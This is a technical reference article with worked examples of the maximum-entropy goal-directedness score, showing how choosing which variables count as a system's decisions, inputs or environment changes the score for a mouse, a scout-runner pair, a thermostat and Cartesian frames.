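# How maximum-entropy goal-directedness scores change when the line between agent and environment moves: worked examples

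## What the score measures and how it is calculated

Maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG) measures how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a goal than by assuming that it chooses at random. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues proposed it in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) for anything whose behaviour can be described by a causal model, such as an animal in a maze, a thermostat or a game-playing program. The score is in nats, the unit of information based on natural logarithms; a fair coin flip carries 0.693 nats. A system that chooses at random scores zero.

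The score builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that ascribing goals to a system is justified when it helps predict what the system will do. This view doesn't require finding a goal inside the system. MacDermott and colleagues quantify how much ascribing goals helps prediction, partly because many of the harms people fear from advanced AI would come from systems that pursue goals, and developers would like to know how strongly a given system does so.

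Before calculating a score, someone must decide which variables count as the system's choices, which as information available to it, and which as outcomes. Dividing the variables differently can give the same system a different score. The calculations below apply the published definition. The mouse example comes from the paper, and the others are original to this reference.

### Decisions, inputs and outcomes

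A Bayesian network is a diagram of random variables connected by arrows that never form a loop. Each variable has a table of probabilities, with one row for every combination of values of its parents, the variables whose arrows point to it. In a causal Bayesian network, the arrows also represent direct causal influence, and each table describes a local mechanism. An intervention replaces one mechanism and leaves the rest unchanged. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, illustrates the difference between observing and intervening with the example of smoke, which makes fire more likely when you see it but not when you produce it with a smoke machine. MEG needs a causal network because it compares what a system does with what it might have done, and that comparison depends on how the world would have responded to other choices.

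The paper's example is a mouse in the middle of a small grid. A piece of cheese lies to its left or right, with equal probability, and the mouse can tell which. The mouse moves left or right and either gets the cheese or does not. Three variables describe this: the cheese's position *S*, the mouse's move *D*, and the outcome *T*. Arrows run from *S* to *D*, and from *S* and *D* to *T*.

Nothing in the network so far marks the mouse as an agent. The analyst adds that as a hypothesis by choosing one or more decision variables, the variables to count as the system's own choices. Here there is one, *D*. The inputs of a decision variable are its parents in the graph, which it can respond to; here, the only input is *S*. A target variable is one on which the supposed goal depends; here, it is *T*. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome of the target, such as +1 for cheese and −1 for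 no cheese. A network with these labels is a causal influence diagram. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each option for every state of the inputs. The mouse's actual policy is the table that *D* already had.

### The definition, step by step

Knowing that a mouse wants cheese is not enough to predict its behavior, because the mouse may be good or bad at getting it. If the prediction assumed perfect competence, any mouse that was bad at getting cheese would appear not to want it. MEG therefore uses a family of predictions, one for each level of success.

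Many policies may attain the same expected utility, and the method selects the most random of them. This follows the principle of maximum entropy, which is to assume only what the hypothesis asserts, in this case that the system attains that much utility on average. Randomness is measured by causal entropy, which is the entropy of each decision given its inputs, summed over all decisions. Gleave and Toyer (2022) explain the choice of this measure in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Causal entropy conditions each action only on what was available when the system acted, and it excludes the environment's randomness because including it would bias the predictions towards actions with uncertain, possibly risky, results.

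Suppose the mouse gets the cheese 80% of the time, for an expected utility of 0.6. One policy with that result goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8 on either side. Another always goes to cheese on the left but goes to cheese on the right only 60% of the time. The first policy belongs to the maximum-entropy family because its entropy is 0.500 nats, compared with 0.337 for the second. The second policy also favours the left, which the goal of getting cheese does not imply.

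For a single decision, all members of the family have the same form: the probability of an option is proportional to exp(β × its expected utility), where β is the rationality parameter. At β = 0 the policy is uniform. It concentrates on the best option as β rises above zero and on the worst as β falls below zero.

The next step is to choose the member that best predicts the system's actual behaviour. Accuracy here means the average logarithm of the probability that the prediction gave to the choices the system really made. Last, one subtracts the accuracy of the random baseline, in which every decision variable takes each of its options with equal probability. In symbols:

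$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi^{*}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D}\left(\ln \pi^{*}(D\mid \mathrm{Pa}_D)-\ln\frac{1}{|D|}\right)\right]$$

Here π is the system's actual policy, π* ranges over the maximum-entropy family for the utility *U*, the sum is over the decision variables *D*, Pa_D is the set of inputs to *D*, and |*D*| is the number of options at *D*. The average is over what happens when the system follows π.

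For the mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best predictor in the family also gives the cheese a probability of 80%, which corresponds to β = ln 2. Its accuracy is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.500. Uniform guessing has an accuracy of ln ½ = −0.693, and the score is the difference, 0.193 nats. A prediction of 90% would give only 0.148, and one of 70% would give 0.167. A mouse that always goes to the cheese is perfectly predictable at β = ∞, where the accuracy is 0, so it scores 0.693. The lopsided mouse also scores 0.193, because the extra predictability from its leaning to the left is unrelated to the cheese.

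One can read the score as the amount of evidence that an agent is pursuing a given goal with a given level of competence, rather than choosing at random. It is the average log-likelihood ratio between these two hypotheses. Each move of the perfect mouse is twice as probable under the first hypothesis as under the second, which gives a log-likelihood ratio of ln 2, or about 0.693, per move. *Goal-directedness* also has other technical senses. For example, *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the word for how close a model's performance comes to what its capabilities would allow.

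### Scale, ceiling and zero

Utilities have no natural unit, so doubling them or adding a constant should not change a sensible score. MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG stays the same under these changes. The most random policy that reaches a given average of *u* is also the most random policy that reaches the corresponding average of *au* + *b*, so the family of predictions does not change. The proof also covers negative *a*, so a mouse that always avoids the cheese scores 0.693, the same as one that always finds it.

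MEG adapts a method from inverse reinforcement learning, the field that tries to infer a system's goal from its behaviour. A shortcut would be to insert the utility function into the exponential formula and leave β at 1, but the score would then depend on the units of utility. For the mouse that always finds the cheese, the accuracy of the prediction would be −0.13 with utilities of ±1 and −0.018 with utilities of ±2, so the same behaviour would seem more goal-directed after a change of units. Letting β vary removes the problem, because the best β halves when the utilities double.

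The second property is that the score has an upper bound. Because no log-probability exceeds zero, the score can't exceed the sum, over the decision variables, of the logarithm of the number of options. One two-way choice allows at most 0.693 nats, and ten allow at most 6.93. A system reaches the bound when its policy is the only optimal one or the only worst one. If several policies are equally good, the most random optimal policy mixes them, so it predicts any single one of them less than perfectly.

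Third, the score is zero when the decisions have no causal path to the utility. Every policy then attains the same expected utility, so the family contains only the uniform policy, which is the most random. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, imagine the mouse in a grid with no cheese. They point out that no behaviour can then score above zero, so all behaviours count as equally directed at the missing cheese. This is correct, and it limits what one can infer from a zero, because the mouse may be searching as hard as it can even though its moves cannot affect the utility.

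### When nobody knows the goal

An analyst often suspects which variables a system cares about without knowing which values of those variables it prefers. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a content recommender that may be trying to influence its users' preferences in some unknown direction. For such cases they define a second version of the score, which takes target variables instead of a utility function. It is the highest score obtained by any utility function that depends only on the targets.

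With the cheese outcome as the target, this is easy. The scale of a utility function does not matter, so only three are meaningfully different: one that prefers cheese, one that prefers no cheese, and one that is indifferent. With richer targets, the class of utility functions grows quickly, and enlarging it never lowers the score. The score is zero unless the decisions influence at least one target variable, but the targets may also include variables upstream of the decisions.

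A theorem in the same paper covers decisions that affect a distant outcome only through some intermediate variables, so that once those variables are known, the decisions give no further information about the outcome. In that case, the score for the intermediate variables is at least as high as the score for the distant outcome. This is because we can give each intermediate state the average utility of the outcomes that follow from it. The new utility function ranks policies exactly as the old one did, so a nearer goal can predict any behaviour that the distant goal predicts. An investigator who suspects a system of pursuing a distant goal can therefore look for evidence in its more immediate effects.

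### Computing the score over many steps

In a Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step choice, the system observes the current state, picks an action, and moves to a new state that depends only on the old state, the action and chance. Soft value iteration finds the maximum-entropy policies for such a process. It starts at the last step, where the value of an action is its expected utility, and works backwards. At each earlier step, the value of an action is its immediate utility plus the expected value of the state it leads to, and the value of a state is a "soft" maximum over the actions available in it, (1/β) ln Σ exp(β × value). As Gleave and Toyer note, this is ordinary value iteration with the soft maximum replacing the hard one. The policy then picks each action with probability proportional to exp(β × value).

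The last step is to tune β. The algorithm raises β when the real system gets more utility than the soft policy and lowers it when the system gets less. Accuracy has a single peak in β, so this procedure cannot settle on the wrong value. For a perfectly optimal system, β grows without limit, but the score still converges. When the utility function is unknown, a neural network can supply one, and the algorithm adjusts the network's weights along with β. That search may stop at a local peak, so its result is only a lower bound on the score. Recorded runs can replace the system's policy, but the method still needs access to the environment because it has to try out other policies there.

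### A short form for tasks that succeed or fail

Many tasks have just two outcomes that matter. For these the whole calculation can collapse into one line. Let *p* be the system's success rate and *q* the success rate of random choice. Then

$$\mathrm{MEG}=p\,\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\,\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

provided that three conditions hold. Every decision variable has everything earlier among its inputs: the starting situation and all previous choices. The starting situation and the choices together settle the outcome, with no further chance involved. And *q* is the same in every starting situation.

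The derivation only requires counting action sequences. Let *N* be the number of possible sequences, which is the product of the numbers of options at each step. Random choice gives each sequence probability 1/*N*, so *qN* of the sequences succeed and (1−*q*)*N* fail. Because each decision can depend on everything before it, a policy can produce any distribution over whole sequences if the probabilities at each step are chosen suitably. Finding the most random policy with success rate *u* therefore means finding the most random distribution over sequences with that success rate.

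That distribution spreads *u* evenly over the successful sequences and 1−*u* evenly over the failing ones. Any unevenness within either group would cost entropy and leave the success rate where it was. It also uses the same *u* in every starting situation, for the reason that ruled out the lopsided mouse. So each successful sequence has probability *u*/(*qN*), which is *u*/*q* times its probability under random choice, and each failing one has (1−*u*)/(1−*q*) times its random probability. The system succeeds with frequency *p*, so the average log-ratio is

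$$p\,\ln\frac{u}{q}+(1-p)\,\ln\frac{1-u}{1-q}$$

and it remains to pick the best *u*. The shortfall from choosing some *u* other than *p* is p ln(p/u) + (1−p) ln((1−p)/(1−u)). This is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Levine describes as the mean excess surprise of an observer who holds the wrong probabilities. By Gibbs' inequality it is never negative, and it vanishes only when the two distributions agree. So *u* = *p*, and the short form follows. The result is itself a Kullback–Leibler divergence, between the system's odds of success and those of chance. Gleave and Toyer prove the general fact underneath: when actions have certain results, the probability of a whole trajectory in these models depends only on the total reward it earns.

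The mouse meets all three conditions, and *p* = 0.8 with *q* = 0.5 gives back 0.193. Holding the success rate at 80% and changing the difficulty shows how much depends on *q*:

| Success rate of random choice | Score at 80% success | Score at 100% success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.007 | 0.288 |
| 0.50 | 0.193 | 0.693 |
| 0.25 | 0.666 | 1.386 |
| 0.01 | 3.186 | 4.605 |

A system that never fails scores ln(1/*q*), which equals the ceiling only if a single sequence succeeds. Suppose the mouse makes two moves, each a choice between two directions, so the ceiling is 1.386. If the cheese is two squares away and both moves must be correct, *q* is ¼ and a perfect mouse scores 1.386. If the cheese is one square away and the second move makes no difference, *q* is ½ and a perfect mouse scores 0.693. The second score is lower because only the first move is evidence that the mouse is pursuing the cheese.

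In the harder version, the most random policy with an 80% success rate gives the one good sequence probability 0.8 and each of the three bad ones 0.067. It makes the right first move with probability 0.867 and then the right second move with probability 0.923. After a wrong first move, it chooses either second move with equal probability, since neither can lead to success.

The short form can give the wrong score when its conditions don't hold. Suppose the mouse always heads for the cheese, but the floor is slippery and one time in five it slides to the other side. Its success rate is 0.8, so the short form would give 0.193. The true score is 0.693, because MEG scores the mouse's choices, not the slide, and the mouse always follows the only optimal policy, which is to head for the cheese.

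The short form makes a smaller error when *q* differs between starting situations. If a flawless system faces *q* = ½ half the time and *q* = ⅛ otherwise, its score is the average of ln 2 and ln 8, or 1.386. The short form uses the average *q* of 5/16 and gives 1.163.

The condition on inputs also affects the score. For example, a system might make two left-or-right choices, succeed if they match, and always pick left for both. If the second choice can see the first, the most random perfect policy makes the first choice by coin flip and then copies it, and the score is 0.693. If the second choice cannot see the first, the only perfect policies are "always left" and "always right". "Always left" predicts the system exactly, so the score is 1.386.

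### CliffWorld

The short form implies that easier goals score lower, given the same degree of success. MacDermott and colleagues tested the same idea in CliffWorld, where the short form does not apply. CliffWorld is a 4-by-10 grid where an agent starts at the top left and tries to reach the top right without stepping on the cliff along the top row. With probability 0.3, wind pushes the agent one square above its intended square. Each step earns +10 in the goal region, −10 on the cliff and −1 anywhere else. The researchers widened the goal region from one square to four, along the top row and the back column, and worked out an optimal policy for each version. They scored each policy for the actual reward and for the best-fitting utility function over states that a neural network could find.

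| Length of goal region | Score for the actual reward (nats) | Score for the best-fitting utility (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

Although all four policies are optimal, the score for the actual reward more than halves between length 1 and length 3. When more policies do well, good performance is weaker evidence that a policy is pursuing the goal. The score then rises to 18.9 at length 4, which the paper does not explain. CliffWorld gives rewards at every step and has wind, so widening the goal changes more than a single probability of success, and the definition does not require the score to fall each time. The data support only the claim that easier goals generally score lower.

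The right-hand column stays roughly level because the optimal policy heads for the nearest goal squares even when the goal region is wide. A utility function that rewards only those squares fits the behaviour just as well and is harder to satisfy by accident, so it scores higher. A search over all utility functions of the state should do at least as well as the actual reward, but at length 1 the searched score is lower because it is only a lower bound.

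In a second experiment, the agent took a random action with probability ε and an optimal one otherwise. The score for the environment's reward was 2.4 at ε = 0.1, 0.20 at 0.5, and below 0.01 from 0.7 upwards. The best-fitting utility scored 26.1, 2.9 and about 0.1 at the same points. The gap at ε = 0.1 probably arises because a maximum-entropy policy makes mistakes that lose a lot of reward much less often than mistakes that lose little, while this agent is as likely to step off the cliff as to take a harmless detour. No value of β describes such an agent well, even though nine tenths of its moves follow the optimal policy.

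### What the authors warn about

MacDermott and colleagues list the choice of variables among the limitations of their measure. If the target is the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, since some utility function always rewards doing exactly what the system did, so scoring a language model with respect to the text it writes would tell us very little. They avoid this by using states of the world as the target instead. A score can also be misleadingly low if the system is strongly directed at something the chosen variables leave out. The same behaviour can get different scores depending on whether an outcome is recorded as yes-or-no or finely graded, and on how finely the decisions are described. MacDermott and colleagues advise treating MEG as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides about a policy's goal-directedness, and not taking a lack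 of evidence for a lack of goals.

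## Three ways to move a variable across the line

An analyst who counts a component as part of a system can treat it as hidden machinery and look only at what the whole system does, or treat its output as one more choice that the system makes. These readings usually give different scores, and leaving the component outside the system can give yet another.

Suppose one mouse, the runner, can't tell whether the cheese is on the left or right, but another mouse, the scout, can. The scout squeaks once for left and twice for right, and gives the correct signal 90% of the time. The runner always goes to the side the squeak indicates. The four variables are the cheese's position *S*, the squeak *C*, the runner's move *D* and the outcome *T*. Arrows run from *S* to *C*, from *C* to *D*, and from both *S* and *D* to *T*.

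### Expose, absorb and promote

*Exposing* the scout means counting it as part of the environment and listing its squeak as an input to the runner's decision. The graph stays as it is, with *D* as the only decision variable and *C* as its only input. Following the squeak is the runner's only optimal policy, and the runner always follows it, so the score is 0.693 nats. In the random baseline, the runner flips a coin while the scout squeaks as usual.

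*Absorbing* the scout means counting it as part of the system and averaging over its squeaks. This removes *C* from the graph and adds an arrow straight from *S* to *D*. *D* is still the only decision variable, but its input is now the position of the cheese. The pair goes towards the cheese 90% of the time, which gives a score of 0.368. The scout's mistakes now count as the pair's, whereas under exposure they were bad luck that the runner could not have avoided.

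To *promote* the scout is to count its squeak as a further decision of the system. *C* becomes a decision variable with input *S*, *D* keeps its input *C*, and in the random baseline both mice choose at random. The calculation is harder here, because the runner cannot see the cheese and a squeak is only as good as the runner's response to it. At a given success rate, the most random pair of policies spreads the unreliability evenly, so that the squeak is correct with some probability *a* and the runner follows it with the same probability *a*. The best fit is *a* = 0.95, halfway between the scout's 90% and the runner's 100%. Its accuracy is 1.9 ln 0.95 + 0.1 ln 0.05 = −0.397, and subtracting the baseline of −1.386 gives 0.989. (The family also contains the reverse code, in which the scout squeaks the wrong way and the runner does the opposite, but that code predicts these two mice badly.)

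| Treatment of the scout | Decision variables | Input to the runner's move | Ceiling | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expose | Move | Squeak | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Absorb | Move | Cheese position | 0.693 | 0.368 |
| Promote | Squeak and move | Squeak | 1.386 | 0.989 |

Absorbing a variable isn't always possible. Suppose both mice can see the cheese, and the second mouse works a gate in front of the cheese that the runner can also see. The gate affects the outcome both directly and through the runner's response. Averaging over the gate could leave the runner's move and the outcome with a hidden common cause, and the reduced graph would then give wrong answers about what would have happened if the runner had moved differently. The safe options are to expose or promote the gate.

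Suppose the gate is open 80% of the time and the runner heads for the cheese whenever it is open. With the gate exposed, the random baseline succeeds 40% of the time. The runner's move matters only when the gate is open, so the score is 0.8 × 0.693 = 0.555. With the gate promoted, the random baseline succeeds 25% of the time, and the short form gives 0.666. If the gate is open only 20% of the time, exposing it gives 0.139 and promoting it gives 0.007, because the gate and runner together do slightly worse than chance. Promotion can therefore lower the score when the promoted component serves the goal badly.

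The same question arises in actor-critic systems, a common arrangement in reinforcement learning in which a critic forecasts the reward of each action and an actor uses the forecasts to pick one. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) counts a part as a decision-maker if it would behave differently had its effects on the world been different, so both parts qualify. If the analyst draws the actor as plain mechanism and the critic as the only decision-maker, the usual analysis of incentives implies that the system has no incentive to influence the reward, which the paper rejects as wrong. A coarser graph with one agent and fewer variables correctly shows that incentive. Drawing the coarser graph is close to absorbing. The paper's two-agent graph resembles promotion, except that each part has its own utility, while MEG scores all decision variables against a single utility.

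### Promotion always raises the ceiling

Promoting a variable with *k* options adds ln *k* to the ceiling, but it doesn't necessarily raise the score. If the variable makes no difference to the utility, it adds nothing to the score.

To prove this, suppose there is no causal path from the promoted variable *C* to the utility. Expected utility then depends only on the policies of the other decision variables. Causal entropy is a sum with a separate term for *C*, and fixing the expected utility doesn't constrain that term. Every maximum-entropy policy therefore gives each of *C*'s *k* options probability 1/*k*, and the policies for the other decisions are the same as before the promotion. In the MEG formula, *C* contributes ln(1/*k*) − ln(1/*k*) = 0, whatever *C* actually does. MacDermott and colleagues prove the case where none of the decisions can affect the utility, and this proof applies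 the same idea to one decision at a time.

The result also covers some variables that do have a path to the utility. Let *C* affect the utility only through a later decision *D*, and let the other inputs of *D*, written *X*, include everything that *C* can respond to. Then

$$H(C\mid X)+H(D\mid X,C)\;\le\;\ln k+H(D\mid X)$$

because no variable with *k* options has more entropy than ln *k*, and extra information never raises the entropy of *D* on average. The utility depends only on *X* and *D*, so a policy that makes *C* uniform and lets *D* ignore it reaches the upper limit without changing the expected utility. Once again the prediction for *C* is uniform, and *C* earns nothing.

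If the runner could see the cheese, the squeak would be redundant in this way. Promoting the scout would still double the ceiling, to 1.386, but a runner that always found the cheese would still score 0.693. Its score as a fraction of the ceiling would drop from 100% to 50% because the ceiling would now include a squeak the runner didn't need. In the original example, the runner needs the squeak, so the condition fails and promotion raises the score.

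When the analyst supplies target variables instead of a utility function, the targets must also exclude the promoted variable, because a system's own choices are uninformative as a target. The same problem arises when a thermostat's target variable is also counted as its decision.

### Inputs that the prediction ignores

Whether a further input *R* changes the score depends on what it adds to the other inputs *X*. If *X* already determines the expected utility of each action, exposing *R* and absorbing it both give the same score as *X* alone.

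The proof for a single decision takes two steps. By assumption, E[*U* | *d*, *x*, *r*] = E[*U* | *d*, *x*] for every action *d*. Substituting this into the form that all the predictions share gives

$$\pi^{*}(d\mid x,r)=\frac{\exp(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid d,x,r])}{\sum_{d'}\exp(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid d',x,r])}=\frac{\exp(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid d,x])}{\sum_{d'}\exp(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid d',x])}=\pi^{*}(d\mid x)$$

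so the prediction ignores *R*. Its accuracy then depends only on how often the system takes each action at each value of *X*, and averaging over *R* does not alter those frequencies.

For example, suppose a program with a random number generator steers the mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The program draws a digit from 0 to 9, heads for the cheese on 0 to 7, and heads away on 8 or 9. Exposing the digit leaves the score at 0.193, even though the cheese's position and the digit together determine every move. If a predictor could use the digit in any way, it would never be wrong and the score would be 0.693. But the digit carries no information about where the cheese is, so it doesn't improve a prediction based on the mouse wanting cheese. The difference of 0.500 nats is predictability that comes from the generator and not from the goal. Promoting the digit raises the ceiling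 by ln 10, or 2.303, but also leaves the score at 0.193.

Every randomised policy can be described as having such a generator. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) defines a policy as a function of the inputs and of an unmodelled random variable attached to the decision. Under this definition, the analyst does not have to decide which side of the line that variable is on.

The same paper contains the closest published concept to the irrelevant-input rule. An input is *nonrequisite* if the graph alone guarantees that, given the decision and the other inputs, it carries no further information about the utility downstream of the decision. In Everitt and colleagues' example, a university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Gender is nonrequisite because it has no effect on grades in the graph, but high school is requisite. A nonrequisite input always satisfies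 the condition above.

An input can change MEG even if it can't improve the best attainable result. Suppose the mouse also sees the size of the cheese, which is worth 1 or 3 with equal probability, while finding no cheese is worth 0. Heading for the cheese is best either way, so knowing the size has no value. But a maximum-entropy policy heads for the cheese more often when it is worth more. The best-fitting one goes towards a small cheese 64% of the time and a large one 85% of the time. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time regardless of size fits this less well, so its score falls from 0.193 to 0.158 when the analyst exposes the size.

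The proof also works for several decisions, using soft value iteration, provided that at every step *R* gives no information about the utility or the next state beyond what the other inputs give. The values at the last step then do not depend on *R*, so neither do the values at the step before, and so on back to the start. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022) extends the graphical test to many decisions. Removing one nonrequisite input can make another nonrequisite, so the procedure removes them one at a time, and the order does not affect the result.

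One graph in that paper has a first decision that affects the utility both directly and through a second decision. Seeing the first decision when making the second has no value, even though it looks useful, because one can fix the first in advance. The system that succeeds when its two choices match has the same graph, and hiding its first choice from its second raised the score without changing the best attainable result.

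### Preprocessing and performance guarantees

Reinforcement learning researchers had met a version of this problem before anyone defined MEG. A program that learns to play video games often shrinks the screen image before using it. We can count the shrinking as part of the environment or the agent, and the program runs identically either way. But Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, points out that the optimal value function generally differs between the two cases. This function gives the best long-run reward obtainable from each state and action, and what counts as a state depends on where the line is.

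His smallest example is a contextual bandit, a task with a single step in which the learner sees a context, acts and receives a reward. The task has two equally likely contexts and only one action, which gives a reward of 1 in the first context and 0 in the second. The learner's only model predicts a reward of 0.5 in both. A second description of the task merges the contexts into one, where the action gives a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability and the model again predicts 0.5. A learner that cannot tell the contexts apart cannot distinguish these descriptions.

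The standard guarantee for such a learner is

$$v\;\ge\;v^{*}-2\sqrt{C(\epsilon+\epsilon_{\text{approx}})}$$

where *v* is the reward that the learned policy earns, *v*\* is the best possible reward, *C* measures how well the data cover the actions (here 1), ε is the error from limited data (here 0), and ε_approx is the mean squared gap between the best available model and the true expected rewards. With the contexts merged, the model is exactly right and the guarantee is 0.5. With the contexts separate, the model is off by 0.5 each time, so the squared gap is 0.25 and the guarantee is 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = −0.5. As rewards are never below 0, that is no guarantee at all. The learner earns 0.5 on average in any case, since it has only one action.

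Jiang gives a sufficient condition for an analysis to have the same result wherever the line is. The analysis's assumptions and its notion of the best value may refer to states and actions only through the outputs of the learner's own candidate functions, averaged over data that could arise naturally. A candidate function gives the same number on a recorded data point under every description, so these averages don't depend on the description. The functions must be the learner's own because a function that picks out a single state would reintroduce the state description. An analysis that meets this condition guarantees 0.5 for both versions of the bandit. Jiang describes the condition as a guideline, not a rigorous criterion, and he does not want theorists to give up analyses that depend on the line, which are often mathematically easier.

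MEG does not meet the condition, because its maximum-entropy predictions need the expected utility of each action given each value of the inputs, and that changes when the inputs change. The average utility that a system actually obtains does not depend on where the line is drawn, and neither does the return of a fixed policy from the usual starting states in Jiang's analysis.

An extreme choice of line, which he calls "boundary 0", puts all future random draws into the starting state, as if a game's state included the state of the simulator's random number generator. Every environment then becomes deterministic. An algorithm that tries to learn the optimal values of such an environment is competing with an agent that knows every chance event in advance.

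An analyst who lists an input that the system cannot sense is using MEG to score it against a better-informed agent. The slippery floor is an example. The mouse always heads for the cheese, slides to the other side one time in five, and scores 0.693. If the analyst lists the random draw behind the slide as an input to the mouse's decision, the best move whenever a slide is coming is away from the cheese. The mouse never makes that move because it cannot sense the draw, so its moves match the new optimal policy 80% of the time and its score falls to 0.193. The draw that steered the program's mouse was harmless because it did not affect which move was better.

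A mismatch of this kind can also make an expert useless as a teacher. Jiang constructs a task whose last step offers two actions, only one of which is rewarded. The expert can see which one, so it always gets the reward, whatever its earlier moves. The learner can't see this and needs good earlier moves to improve its odds. The expert's earlier moves would also add nothing to its MEG score, because they don't affect utility when the expert can see the rewarded action.

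### Externalizing and internalizing in Cartesian frames

*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) treats moving the line as an exact operation. A Cartesian frame consists of a set *A* of options for the agent, a set *E* of states of the environment, and a function that assigns a resulting world *a*·*e* to each pair. It can be written as a table with a row for each option, a column for each state, and a world in each cell. For example, if a person can take an umbrella or leave it, and it can rain or stay dry, the table is two-by-two and contains four worlds.

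*Internalizing* moves part of the environment into the agent. We divide *E* into a set *F* of groups. The new agent chooses a group as well as one of its old options, and the new environment chooses one member from every group. If the function *q* records the environment's choices, then group *f* and option *a* lead to the world *a*·*q*(*f*). In the umbrella example, if rain and dry weather are each a group of one, the environment has nothing left to choose. The new table therefore has one column for the environment and four rows for the agent: umbrella in rain, umbrella in dry weather, no umbrella in rain, and no umbrella in dry weather.

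*Externalizing* moves part of the agent's choice into the environment. We divide *A* into groups and call the set of groups *B*. The environment chooses a group *b* as well as its old state *e*, and the agent chooses one member of every group in advance. If *q*(*b*) is the member the agent chose from group *b*, the resulting world is *q*(*b*)·*e*. Each operation also has a companion version that transfers the other part of the choice instead.

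One might expect externalizing the weather to undo the internalizing. Grouping the four rows by weather gives this table instead:

| Agent's option | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the umbrella | Umbrella, rain | Umbrella, dry |
| Take it only in rain | Umbrella, rain | No umbrella, dry |
| Take it only in dry weather | No umbrella, rain | Umbrella, dry |
| Never take it | No umbrella, rain | No umbrella, dry |

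The agent started with two options and now has four, because it can respond to the weather. A comment under *Committing, Assuming, Externalizing, and Internalizing*, an online post that defines these operations, uses the umbrella example to correct the idea that externalizing the rain is enough to make it observable. Externalizing the rain in the original table changes nothing. The agent can condition on the rain only after someone internalizes and then externalizes it.

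Internalizing roughly corresponds to promoting. In the table above, the weather is outside the agent but available to it as an input, which roughly corresponds to exposing. Absorbing has no exact counterpart because it requires averaging, and frames contain no probabilities. Garrabrant and colleagues leave probabilities and a full theory of utility to later work, so frames have no entropy, random baseline or score.

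To score the example, suppose that rain has a probability of one half, and that the utility is 1 if the person takes the umbrella when it rains or leaves it when it's dry, and 0 otherwise. A person who always chooses correctly scores 0.693 with the weather exposed. Promoting the weather raises the maximum possible score to 1.386 but leaves this person's score at 0.693. The weather affects the utility, but the person can succeed equally easily in rain and in dry weather, so the best prediction still gives rain a probability of one half.

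## A thermostat, its sensor and its room

A thermostat reads a temperature and switches a heater. An analyst scoring its goal-directedness can count the sensor, the room, or both as part of the agent or as part of the environment.

In this example, the room is too cold or too hot with equal probability. The sensor reads "cold" or "hot" and is right 90% of the time. The thermostat turns the heater on when the sensor reads "cold" and off when it reads "hot". The room becomes comfortable if the heater is on when the room is too cold, or off when the room is too hot. Comfort has a utility of 1 and discomfort a utility of 0.

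### A standard hard case

Philosophers have long used the thermostat to test theories about which things have goals. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, the computer scientist McCarthy (1979) credited a simple thermostat with three possible beliefs (the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He admitted that nobody needs these beliefs to understand a thermostat, and that he defended them partly as a provocation. But he also argued that thermostats measure temperature in many ways, and that a description in terms of beliefs fits all of them, while a description of the mechanism fits only one kind.

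Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, argued that we can predict a thermostat's behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, but ranked it lowest among the things we can treat this way. The same control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were connected to other inputs and outputs, so little about it is specific to heat. A device with many ways of sensing the cold and many ways of dealing with it would be much harder to adapt to another job, and Dennett thought its beliefs would be about heat in a fuller sense. MEG does not reflect this difference because it depends only on probabilities and utilities, so a tank regulator with the same probabilities as the thermostat gets the same score.

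The philosopher Jonathan Bennett broadly agreed with Dennett but thought that Dennett's account attributed beliefs and wants to too many things. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993), he proposed a "unity condition", under which we may explain behaviour by beliefs and wants only if doing so groups together episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. An animal that finds food in many ways, prompted by many different stimuli, meets this condition. A thermostat does not, and neither does an animal that waves its tentacles whenever it detects a certain chemical, because in each case a single kind of stimulus explains every episode.

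MEG has no such condition, because it compares a goal's predictions with chance, not with those of a mechanical rule. The rule "on when the reading is cold, off when it is hot" predicts every action of this thermostat, so its accuracy is 0, the highest possible value, and no goal can predict better. Bennett could therefore accept every score below and still deny that the thermostat wants anything.

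Recent work still disagrees about whether a thermostat is an agent. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) classes it as a "delegated system" rather than an agent, because it only compares the temperature with a setpoint and has nothing to weigh. Kenton and colleagues don't count it as an agent because an existing thermostat would not adapt if its heater began to cool the room. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) uses the thermostat to argue that the answer depends on choices such as where one draws the boundary.

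### The sensor

If the analyst exposes the sensor, the reading is the only input to the thermostat's decision. After a reading of "cold", the room is cold 90% of the time, so turning the heater on has an expected utility of 0.9 and leaving it off has 0.1. The reverse holds after "hot". Following the reading is the only optimal policy, and the thermostat always follows it, so the score is 0.693 nats, which is 100% of the ceiling.

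If the analyst absorbs the sensor, the input is the true temperature. The heater's state matches it 90% of the time, so the score is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2 = 0.368, or 53% of the ceiling. Promoting the sensor instead would give 0.989, or 71% of the doubled ceiling. Both scores are the same as for the scout and the runner because the graph is the same.

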